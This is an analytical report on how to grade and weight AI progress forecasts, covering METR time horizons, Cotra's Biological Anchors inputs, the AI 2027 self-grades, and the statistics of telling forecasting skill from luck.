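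Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Under METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

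To check their version, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted successes on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, including versions of the Brier and log scores, and their method scored better on all 12. Most of the improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, so a forecaster who extends the line to tasks lasting weeks can't assume that each doubling will be as hard as the last.

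METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more secure than its estimate of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler did not test.

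This makes forecasts of the doubling time safer to grade than forecasts of when the horizon will cross a threshold. A factor of 2.3 in either direction would turn a 12-hour horizon into anything from 5 to 28 hours, which could change whether AI is judged to have passed 24 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that factor amounts to about five months of progress.

### How Biological Anchors reaches a date

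Cotra's Biological Anchors forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It estimates the date in stages, some of which are much easier to check than the date itself.

The calculation begins with an estimate of how much computation the training would need with 2020 algorithms. One reference point is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and growing up and learning takes about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years), the total is 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed about 10^41 operations over the course of evolution.

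She put most of the weight between these, on estimates of what it would take to train a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. They have the form

training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

With round numbers of 10^16 operations per second, 10 seconds per example and 10^14 examples, the total is 10^31 operations. If the system can only learn from the results of hour-long tasks, each example takes 3,600 seconds and the total rises to 3.6 × 10^33. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra used short, medium and long versions and gave them a combined weight of 65 percent. She gave 10 percent to the estimate based on evolution, 5 percent to the one based on a human lifetime and 10 percent to one that takes the size of the network from the human genome. The last 10 percent covered the possibility that none of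 these would be enough.

The next stage estimates how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. She also assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply the effective computation developers can afford by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or about 2.5, each year after 2025. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the estimated requirements that fall below that year's effective computation. This chance passes 50 percent in 2052.

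Nobody can score the 2052 date properly yet, because transformative AI has not arrived and the model gave it only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031. Another year without it barely separates the scores of different forecasts. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, a model that gave it a 3 percent chance by then gets a log score of −0.03, and one that gave it 10 percent gets −0.11. But the model's assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms describe the 2020s, so researchers can already check them against measurements made since.

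### Grading the three inputs

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Up 2.4-fold a year from 2016, on course to pass $1 billion by 2027 | Probably too high |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubled about every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021 | About right |
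| Computation needed, thanks to better algorithms | Halves every two to three years | Halves every five to eight months | Far too slow |

The hardware figure comes from *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), which examined 470 graphics chips. Nearly all of its data predate the forecast, so the match mainly confirms that Cotra described the past trend correctly.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, about two years later than Cotra assumed.

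Growth in the size of training runs may since have slowed. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, estimated with great uncertainty that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second at its peak, runs at 40 percent of that and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, compared with the $1.4 billion that Cotra's path gives for 2026.

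Asking forecasters for the spending input would not have helped. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the assumptions in a later compute-based model from Epoch AI with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, while the superforecasters' figures implied 6 to 11 percent and the experts' implied 6 to 20 percent. Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 140 percent a year up to 2024.

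Cotra's largest error was on algorithms. OpenAI researchers had found that the computation needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, and she deliberately assumed slower progress for transformative AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, or by half every 4.6 months. Kaplan likewise wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

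The errors on spending and algorithms partly cancel. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, which makes algorithms about 5 times as efficient between 2020 and 2026. Halving every eight months would make them 512 times as efficient, and a sixfold yearly gain about 47,000 times. Her assumed efficiency gain was too low by a factor of between 100 and 9,000. If her spending assumption was too high by a factor of 10, the model's figure for effective compute in 2026 was too low by a factor of between 10 and 900. At the model's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that puts AI between two and a half and seven and a half years ahead of the model's schedule.

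That calculation is crude. It treats the cost of a Claude model as typical of the frontier, and if rivals spent more, AI is further ahead. Progress in algorithms, as measured on today's benchmarks, also may not carry over to the abilities that transformative AI would need. Finally, the model treats algorithms and computation as separate inputs, but companies need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cheaper hardware therefore speeds up algorithmic progress as well.

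The estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs remain almost untested, and they contribute most of the spread in the final dates. At the measured rates of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 achieves what would have taken between 5 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 in 2020. That is far more than the 10^24 operations estimated for a human lifetime, yet AI has not had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. The lifetime figure therefore looks too low if taken literally, but Cotra had given it only 5 percent of the weight. Accurate forecasts of hardware or algorithmic progress can't show whether the rest of the range is right. In 2022, Cotra revised her own median date for transformative AI to 2040.

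### The several grades of AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might progress to superintelligence. It draws on extrapolated trends, compute forecasts and judgement. In early 2026 the authors graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the story. A pace of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast.

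The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted rise. AI 2027 also predicted that a leading company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June, and OpenAI did so in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that one long passage was already true when they published it.

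The figure of 65 percent comes from averaging within categories and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concern computation, which mostly grew as predicted, so a direct average gives computation nearly half the weight. If those seven had a pace of 1.0 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the direct average would be 0.73 and the category average 0.60. The authors preferred categories because they were more uncertain about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computation than about the amount itself. That is reasonable, but someone testing a compute-based forecasting method could have equally good reason to prefer the direct average.

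The accuracy score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. The graph originally published with the model contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and METR's horizon grew at 0.66 times that curve's pace. Readers saw the published graph, but the corrected curve is a better guide to what the model can do. If weights were inversely proportional to squared error, the corrected curve, with an error of 0.04, would get about 70 times the weight of the published one, with an error of 0.34.

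Even the corrected curve will be hard to match. It reaches an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, but the longest that METR had measured by the spring was just over three hours. Personal judgement could also be graded. In 2025 the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have flaws that he hadn't found.

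Critics can also grade forecasts against a different outcome. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecast horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, the ratios were 111 and 114. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress and a factor of 111 is about 27. AI 2027's curve was a forecast of METR's measure, so Naam's comparison doesn't overturn the grade of 1.04. But the internal figures are closer to the right outcome for someone who wants to know when AI will do a researcher's job.

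The authors regraded AI 2027 in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, with 75 percent as their working figure. Some of the rise from 65 percent may come from changes in what they counted. They dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where AI 2027 had done badly, and the late-2025 computation figures, where it had mostly done well. They also split their estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate figures for public and internal systems. All these changes are defensible, but the authors made them after seeing the results, and the grade directly affects their forecasts. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028.

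## Can so few outcomes separate skill from luck?

The published track records on AI are too short to show which of two good forecasters is better, and they provide even less evidence than their length suggests because the outcomes of many questions are correlated. Research on superforecasters shows that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but establishing this took hundreds of questions and thousands of volunteers.

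### How many questions it takes

To compare two forecasters, take the difference between their Brier scores on each question and average these differences. Suppose the true average difference is δ, and the differences vary from question to question with a standard deviation of s. The comparison then needs about this many independent questions:

n ≈ 7.84 s²/δ²

With that many outcomes, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap and a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting one between equal forecasters. The constant comes from these two percentages. A 5 percent error rate requires an average difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and an 80 percent chance of detection adds another 0.84. The sum is 2.80, and its square is 7.84.

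For example, if the true gap is 0.02 and the spread is 0.15, about 440 questions are needed. A gap of 0.02 separates a forecaster who always states the true probability from one who is always 14 percentage points off. Two good forecasters would usually be closer than that, and a gap of 0.01 would require about 1,760 questions.

The spread depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the spread due to chance is no larger than the typical difference between their probabilities. If they nearly agree, luck affects both scores similarly, so a given gap is easier to detect. For example, Metaculus has two ways of pooling its users' forecasts, and their scores differed by 0.025 on 64 yes/no questions about AI. With a spread of 0.15, confirming that gap would take about 280 questions. But both pools draw on the same users, so the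 spread may be smaller, and at 0.08, 80 questions would be enough.

Simulations give similar results. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compares a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contain random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one about 24 percent of the time.

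Most AI records are shorter than that. With the same illustrative spread of 0.15, the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament are enough to reliably detect only gaps of 0.07 or more. The tournament's four published AI outcomes are enough to reliably detect only gaps of 0.21 or more. Both figures assume that the questions are independent.

### When 38 questions count as five

AI questions are rarely independent, because in a year of fast progress whoever expected it gains on many benchmarks at once. Let ρ be the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions. The effective number of questions is then

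n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, 38 questions carry as much information as 38/8.4, or about 4.5, independent ones. A thousand questions would be equivalent to 4.98, and the total could never exceed 5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Even a correlation of 0.02 would reduce 38 questions to the equivalent of about 22 and set a ceiling of 50, far below the 440 in the example.

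Outcomes are probably less correlated across a mixture of subjects than within AI. A surprise in AI has little effect on the price of hydrogen, so a record that covers both contains more independent evidence. But that record measures general forecasting skill, and someone weighting AI forecasts wants to know about skill at forecasting AI.

### The tournament's four AI outcomes

The 2022 tournament shows how much the weight on the experts depends on the correlation. For the four AI outcomes that the Forecasting Research Institute published, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios gives the odds of about 65 to 1, which correspond to the 98 percent weight on the experts.

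Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each outcome is separate evidence. All four may instead reflect one surprise, that AI progressed faster than people expected. In that case, the evidence is worth roughly one typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, which gives the experts a weight of 74 percent. If the outcomes are partly correlated, a rough approach is to raise 2.8 to the power of the effective number of questions.

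| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | Odds for the experts | Weight on the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

The experts' Brier scores were better on all four outcomes, by between 0.12 and 0.32. An ordinary significance test treats the four as independent, and on that assumption equally skilled groups would produce such a consistent gap only about 1.5 percent of the time. But four results with a common cause would also look consistent, so the consistency is weak evidence of skill.

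Another common rule, which weights each group in proportion to one divided by its Brier score, gives the experts a much lower weight from the same data. The experts' average Brier score on the four outcomes was 0.58 and the superforecasters' was 0.82, so the experts get 58 percent. The rule does not account for the length of the record, so the same scores on 400 independent questions would also give 58 percent, when a much higher weight might be justified.

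The four outcomes are also a selective sample, because they come from the institute's account of its main surprises, and the 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress. Surprises of this kind favour whichever group expected more change. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, which suggests a weight near 50 percent.

### How a constant lean can look like skill

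A forecaster who always expects fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast, even if she can't tell which developments will come quickly. Suppose there are 20 questions about whether AI will pass some threshold by a given date, each with a true probability of 50 percent. A forecaster who always answers 65 percent will get a better Brier score than one who always answers 50 percent, the correct probability, if at least 12 of the 20 resolve "yes".

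If the questions are independent, she wins 25 percent of the time. With 100 questions, she would need 58 to resolve "yes", and her chance of winning would fall to 7 percent. But if a single cause makes all the questions resolve the same way, she wins half the time, however many questions there are.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest in which half the contestants always gave probabilities that were too high and half gave ones that were too low. When noticeably more or fewer events happened than the true probabilities implied, some less accurate contestants beat the most accurate ones.

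One way to detect a lean is to check for discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The forecaster who always answers 65 percent has none. Discrimination seems to account for much of the difference between good forecasters and others. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split each of 515 volunteers' questions into halves. Discrimination on one half correlated at 0.57 with accuracy on the other, compared with 0.36 for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happened.

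The four AI outcomes can't provide this check, because all of them happened. A better test would include AI developments that seemed plausible but didn't happen. The tournament's climate questions are a partial substitute. The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters on those questions, and this made them less accurate. A general tendency to expect change would produce this pattern, but the experts may also know more about AI than about hydrogen.

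### Picking the best of many

Choosing the top scorer from a large field makes luck matter more. In Aldous's main simulation, 300 contestants forecast 100 questions, and their typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won.

The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they had nearly the same score. Contestants with errors of around 10 points did worse on average, but their scores varied more. In a field of 300, some of them happened to err towards the actual outcome on most questions, and a few of these finished ahead of everyone with more skill.

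The result depends on the best forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous gave every contestant a typical error of at least 15 points, the more accurate ones won more often, although many winners still came from well outside the top few. He also assumed that contestants err independently. He accepts this as a serious limitation of the model, since real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

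MacKay won a forecasting contest that his mathematics department at the University of York ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His Brier score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had copied probabilities from bookmakers' odds. MacKay estimates that a winner needs a lead of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

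The more candidates there are, the more luck inflates the best one's score. Suppose a group of equally skilled forecasters answer 38 independent questions, and luck alone gives each one's average score a standard error of 0.024. The best of four will appear about 0.025 better than average, and the best of 100 about 0.06 better. Weighting the four broad families of AI forecasting method is therefore less prone to this problem than searching every public forecast for the person who was right about 2025.

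But each family of methods contains many versions, and choosing one after seeing the results is also a search through many candidates. In March 2025, METR's data supported doubling times of both seven months and about four months. The four-month version later came closer, but crediting trend extrapolation with that version would overstate the method's accuracy. A fair record has to use the version forecasters favoured at the time, or an average of the versions then available.

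Analysts can estimate how many false winners to expect from such a search. *The copier line* compares 527 entries on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting by AI systems, with the market prices shown to them, and finds 437 significantly worse than the market. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still look significantly better by chance, and about two significantly worse.

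### How far superforecasters kept their rank

The strongest evidence against these doubts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project scored thousands of volunteers on more than 100 questions a season and named the top 2 percent superforecasters. If their high scores had been due to luck, almost all of them should have fallen back to the average the next year.

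AI Impacts, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, reports that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project kept their status from one year to the next. Across all the project's forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

| What was compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 |
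| Accuracy in one year and the next | 0.65 |
| Accuracy rank in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Rank by prediction-market earnings in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |

Skill explains why all these correlations are positive, and luck is one reason they are below 1. A forecaster's expected lead over the average next year is this year's lead multiplied by the correlation. A lead of two standard deviations should shrink to about 1.3 the next year if the correlation is 0.65, and to 0.8 if it is 0.4. This regression to the mean happens because the people with the highest scores in any year tend to be both skilled and lucky, and only the skill carries over.

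The 70 percent figure looks too high to reflect selection alone. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, only about 27 percent of the top 2 percent should finish in the top 2 percent again. The project had also put its superforecasters into elite teams, which may have improved their forecasts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". The 70 percent figure is therefore good evidence that skill lasts, but it overstates how well a past score alone identifies skill.

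Small tournaments have been less successful at separating skill from luck. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports on two contests about COVID-19 among public health practitioners in England. Only nine people entered both, and their scores in the two were almost uncorrelated.

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. That is fewer than the 440 questions in the earlier example because the task is easier. Volunteers differ widely in skill, so 100 questions can identify a group that is much better than average, but not its best member. AI forecasting has few methods to compare, and the good ones may be similarly accurate.

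### Setting weights between the extremes

Shrinkage turns these considerations into a weight. An analyst keeps only part of the observed gap between two forecasters, and the part to keep is

τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here n is the effective number of questions, s is the spread from question to question, and τ is the typical size of true gaps between forecasters of this kind. A long record makes s²/n small, so the analyst keeps most of the observed gap. The table uses the same illustrative spread of 0.15.

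| Effective number of questions | Share to keep if true gaps are typically 0.02 | Share to keep if true gaps are typically 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 7% | 33% |
| 38 | 40% | 81% |
| 440 | 89% | 98% |

The Good Judgment Project could estimate the equivalent share from its data because it had hundreds of people to compare. The correlation between halves was 0.74, so the best estimate of a volunteer's true lead is about three-quarters of the lead measured on one half. Four families of AI forecasting method are too few to estimate τ reliably, so an analyst has to choose it by judgement.

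Gamblers have a similar reason to be cautious. If a gambler repeatedly bets on a biased coin at even odds, her money grows fastest in the long run when she stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time, where p is her chance of winning. If she believes p is 0.55, she stakes 10 percent. If p is really 0.52, that stake slowly loses money, while 5 percent would still make a profit. MacKay notes that bettors commonly stake only a fixed fraction of the theoretical best amount, because overestimating an advantage is so costly.

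Suppose the tournament's four AI outcomes count as one and true gaps are typically 0.05. The analyst then keeps a tenth of the experts' advantage. Applied roughly to the weights, this cuts the experts' weight from 98 percent to 55 percent, which is a tenth of the way from 50 to 98. The calculation starts from 98 percent rather than 74 because the formula already allows for the correlation.

To justify 74 percent by this rule, the analyst would have to keep half the advantage, which requires true gaps in skill of about 0.15. A forecaster would need a Brier score of 0.10 to beat constant answers of 50 percent by that much. The analyst might believe that gaps on AI questions are this large because the experts know the technology, but four related outcomes can do little to confirm that belief.

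The choice affects forecasts that are still open. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

| How the analyst treats the record | Weight on the experts | Pooled chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent AI outcomes | 98% | 8.8% |
| One AI surprise | 74% | 6.9% |
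| One AI surprise, with shrinkage | 55% | 5.4% |
| All 38 questions, with the groups level | 50% | 5.0% |

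## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to long-term ones and to a changed pace of AI progress?

Nobody has yet shown that people who forecast AI well over a year or two also forecast it well over decades. Several measurements suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024 and again after October 2025, so a method's older results may predict its current accuracy poorly.

### From a few years to several decades

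The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by short-term accuracy would therefore give nearly the same estimates of risk by 2100 as weighting them equally.

The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about 2100 can't show whether the accurate participants' beliefs will turn out to be better, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

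Luck in the accuracy scores may also hide a real relation between short-term skill and views on risk. If only 30 percent of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.30, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. The tournament could therefore easily have missed a modest relation, though it could have revealed a strong one.

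The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. They cover employment in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The answers will show whether participants who did well over three years also did well over eight, though 2030 is still far from 2100.

Political forecasts have been tested over longer periods, of up to 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored estimates made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances of nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

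Short-term results may therefore help identify subjects on which expertise also improves long-range forecasts. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that rarely change, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI capabilities change every few months.

### Agreeing about benchmarks and disagreeing about AGI

Forecasters who expect AGI at very different times can have nearly identical accuracy records. On the AI Digest survey's benchmark questions, people who expected AGI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and people who expected it later had a mean score of 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

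The people who expected AGI sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect AGI later without expecting slower progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench gives AI systems tidy machine-learning problems with quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

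Suppose two forecasters each give an 80 percent chance that AI will pass a certain benchmark score next year. The first gives a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2030 if AI passes that score and 10 percent if it doesn't. The second gives 10 percent either way. Their overall forecasts for AGI by 2030 are then 58 percent and 10 percent.

When AI passes the benchmark score, both forecasters earn a Brier score of 0.04, so any rule that uses only this record weights them equally. But their disagreement has grown from 48 percentage points to 60, because they interpret the result differently. More benchmark questions of this kind wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

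Questions about AI's effects on the economy would test their disagreement more directly. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Most of the survey's results fit his remark, except that AI companies' revenue grew much faster than respondents expected.

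### How two methods can share a past and not a future

Forecasting methods can also have the same track record because they differ only in how they expect the pace of AI progress to change. Suppose AI's time horizon starts at one hour. One method predicts that it will double every 7 months. Another predicts that the first doubling will take 7 months and that each later doubling will take 10 percent less time than the one before.

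| Doublings | Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 8 hours | 21 months | 19 months |
| 5 | 32 hours | 35 months | 29 months |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 70 months | 46 months |

After 19 months, the accelerating method predicts a horizon of 8 hours and the constant one predicts 6.5. These forecasts are too close to tell apart with a measurement as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, and they don't differ by a factor of two until about month 30. By month 70, the constant method predicts about half a working year, while the accelerating method's forecast is already infinite. Two methods with similar early records can therefore make very different long-term forecasts, even if the infinite one needn't be taken literally.

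Bayes' theorem can show how slowly past accuracy identifies the better method. Suppose the accelerating method is right, the horizon is measured after each doubling, and measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the measurements match the method's forecast exactly, its weight rises from 50 percent to only 53 percent after three doublings. It reaches 86 percent after five, but only 17 months then remain until the tenth doubling.

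*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports strong disagreement about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, a disagreement that it says can lead to vastly different forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when a milestone arrives.

### Has the pace of progress changed?

Epoch AI's capabilities index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, that October.

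Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, using only the earlier results, and scored each curve on later results. They then added another result to the data and repeated the test. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

A single straight line did worse than an accelerating alternative on three measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate.

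On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The acceleration may therefore be weaker outside such tasks. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

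METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a later acceleration. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

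That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

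METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

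### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress may come from the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the jump in its time horizon could be real or a statistical artefact, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. *METR Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, but suggested that this might reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, since AI companies concentrate on coding.

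A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. If he is right, a forecaster with access only to public releases would have had a weaker case for changing methods.

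The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. At the end of 2024, their annualised revenues were about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion. If OpenAI then grew 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic 10-fold, their total would grow 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. A forecaster who extrapolated each company separately would predict this increase, which would look like a break in the trend to one who extrapolated only the total.

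Progress could also slow again. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) divides progress into improvements in base models and in reasoning. It argues that base models stopped improving exponentially when larger training runs became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the overall trend going. If reasoning also plateaus and nobody finds another breakthrough, exponential growth ends. The paper suggested that a plateau might come soon. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found capabilities relevant to AI research improving rapidly, so the plateau had not arrived, but nine months of growth can't rule out a later one.

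### Combining forecasts after a structural break

Econometricians call a lasting change in the process being forecast a structural break. One response is to go back to weighting the methods equally. David Hendry and Michael Clements (2004) showed in *Pooling of forecasts* that combining forecasts can help when a break affects the methods differently. For example, if a break makes one method's forecast four months too early and another's six months too late, their average is one month late.

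An equal average gives no such protection when every method errs in the same direction. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Averaging their probabilities for the four published AI outcomes gives about 17 percent, which is less accurate than the experts' forecasts alone. Equal weighting also ignores any real differences in skill that lasted after the pace of AI progress changed.

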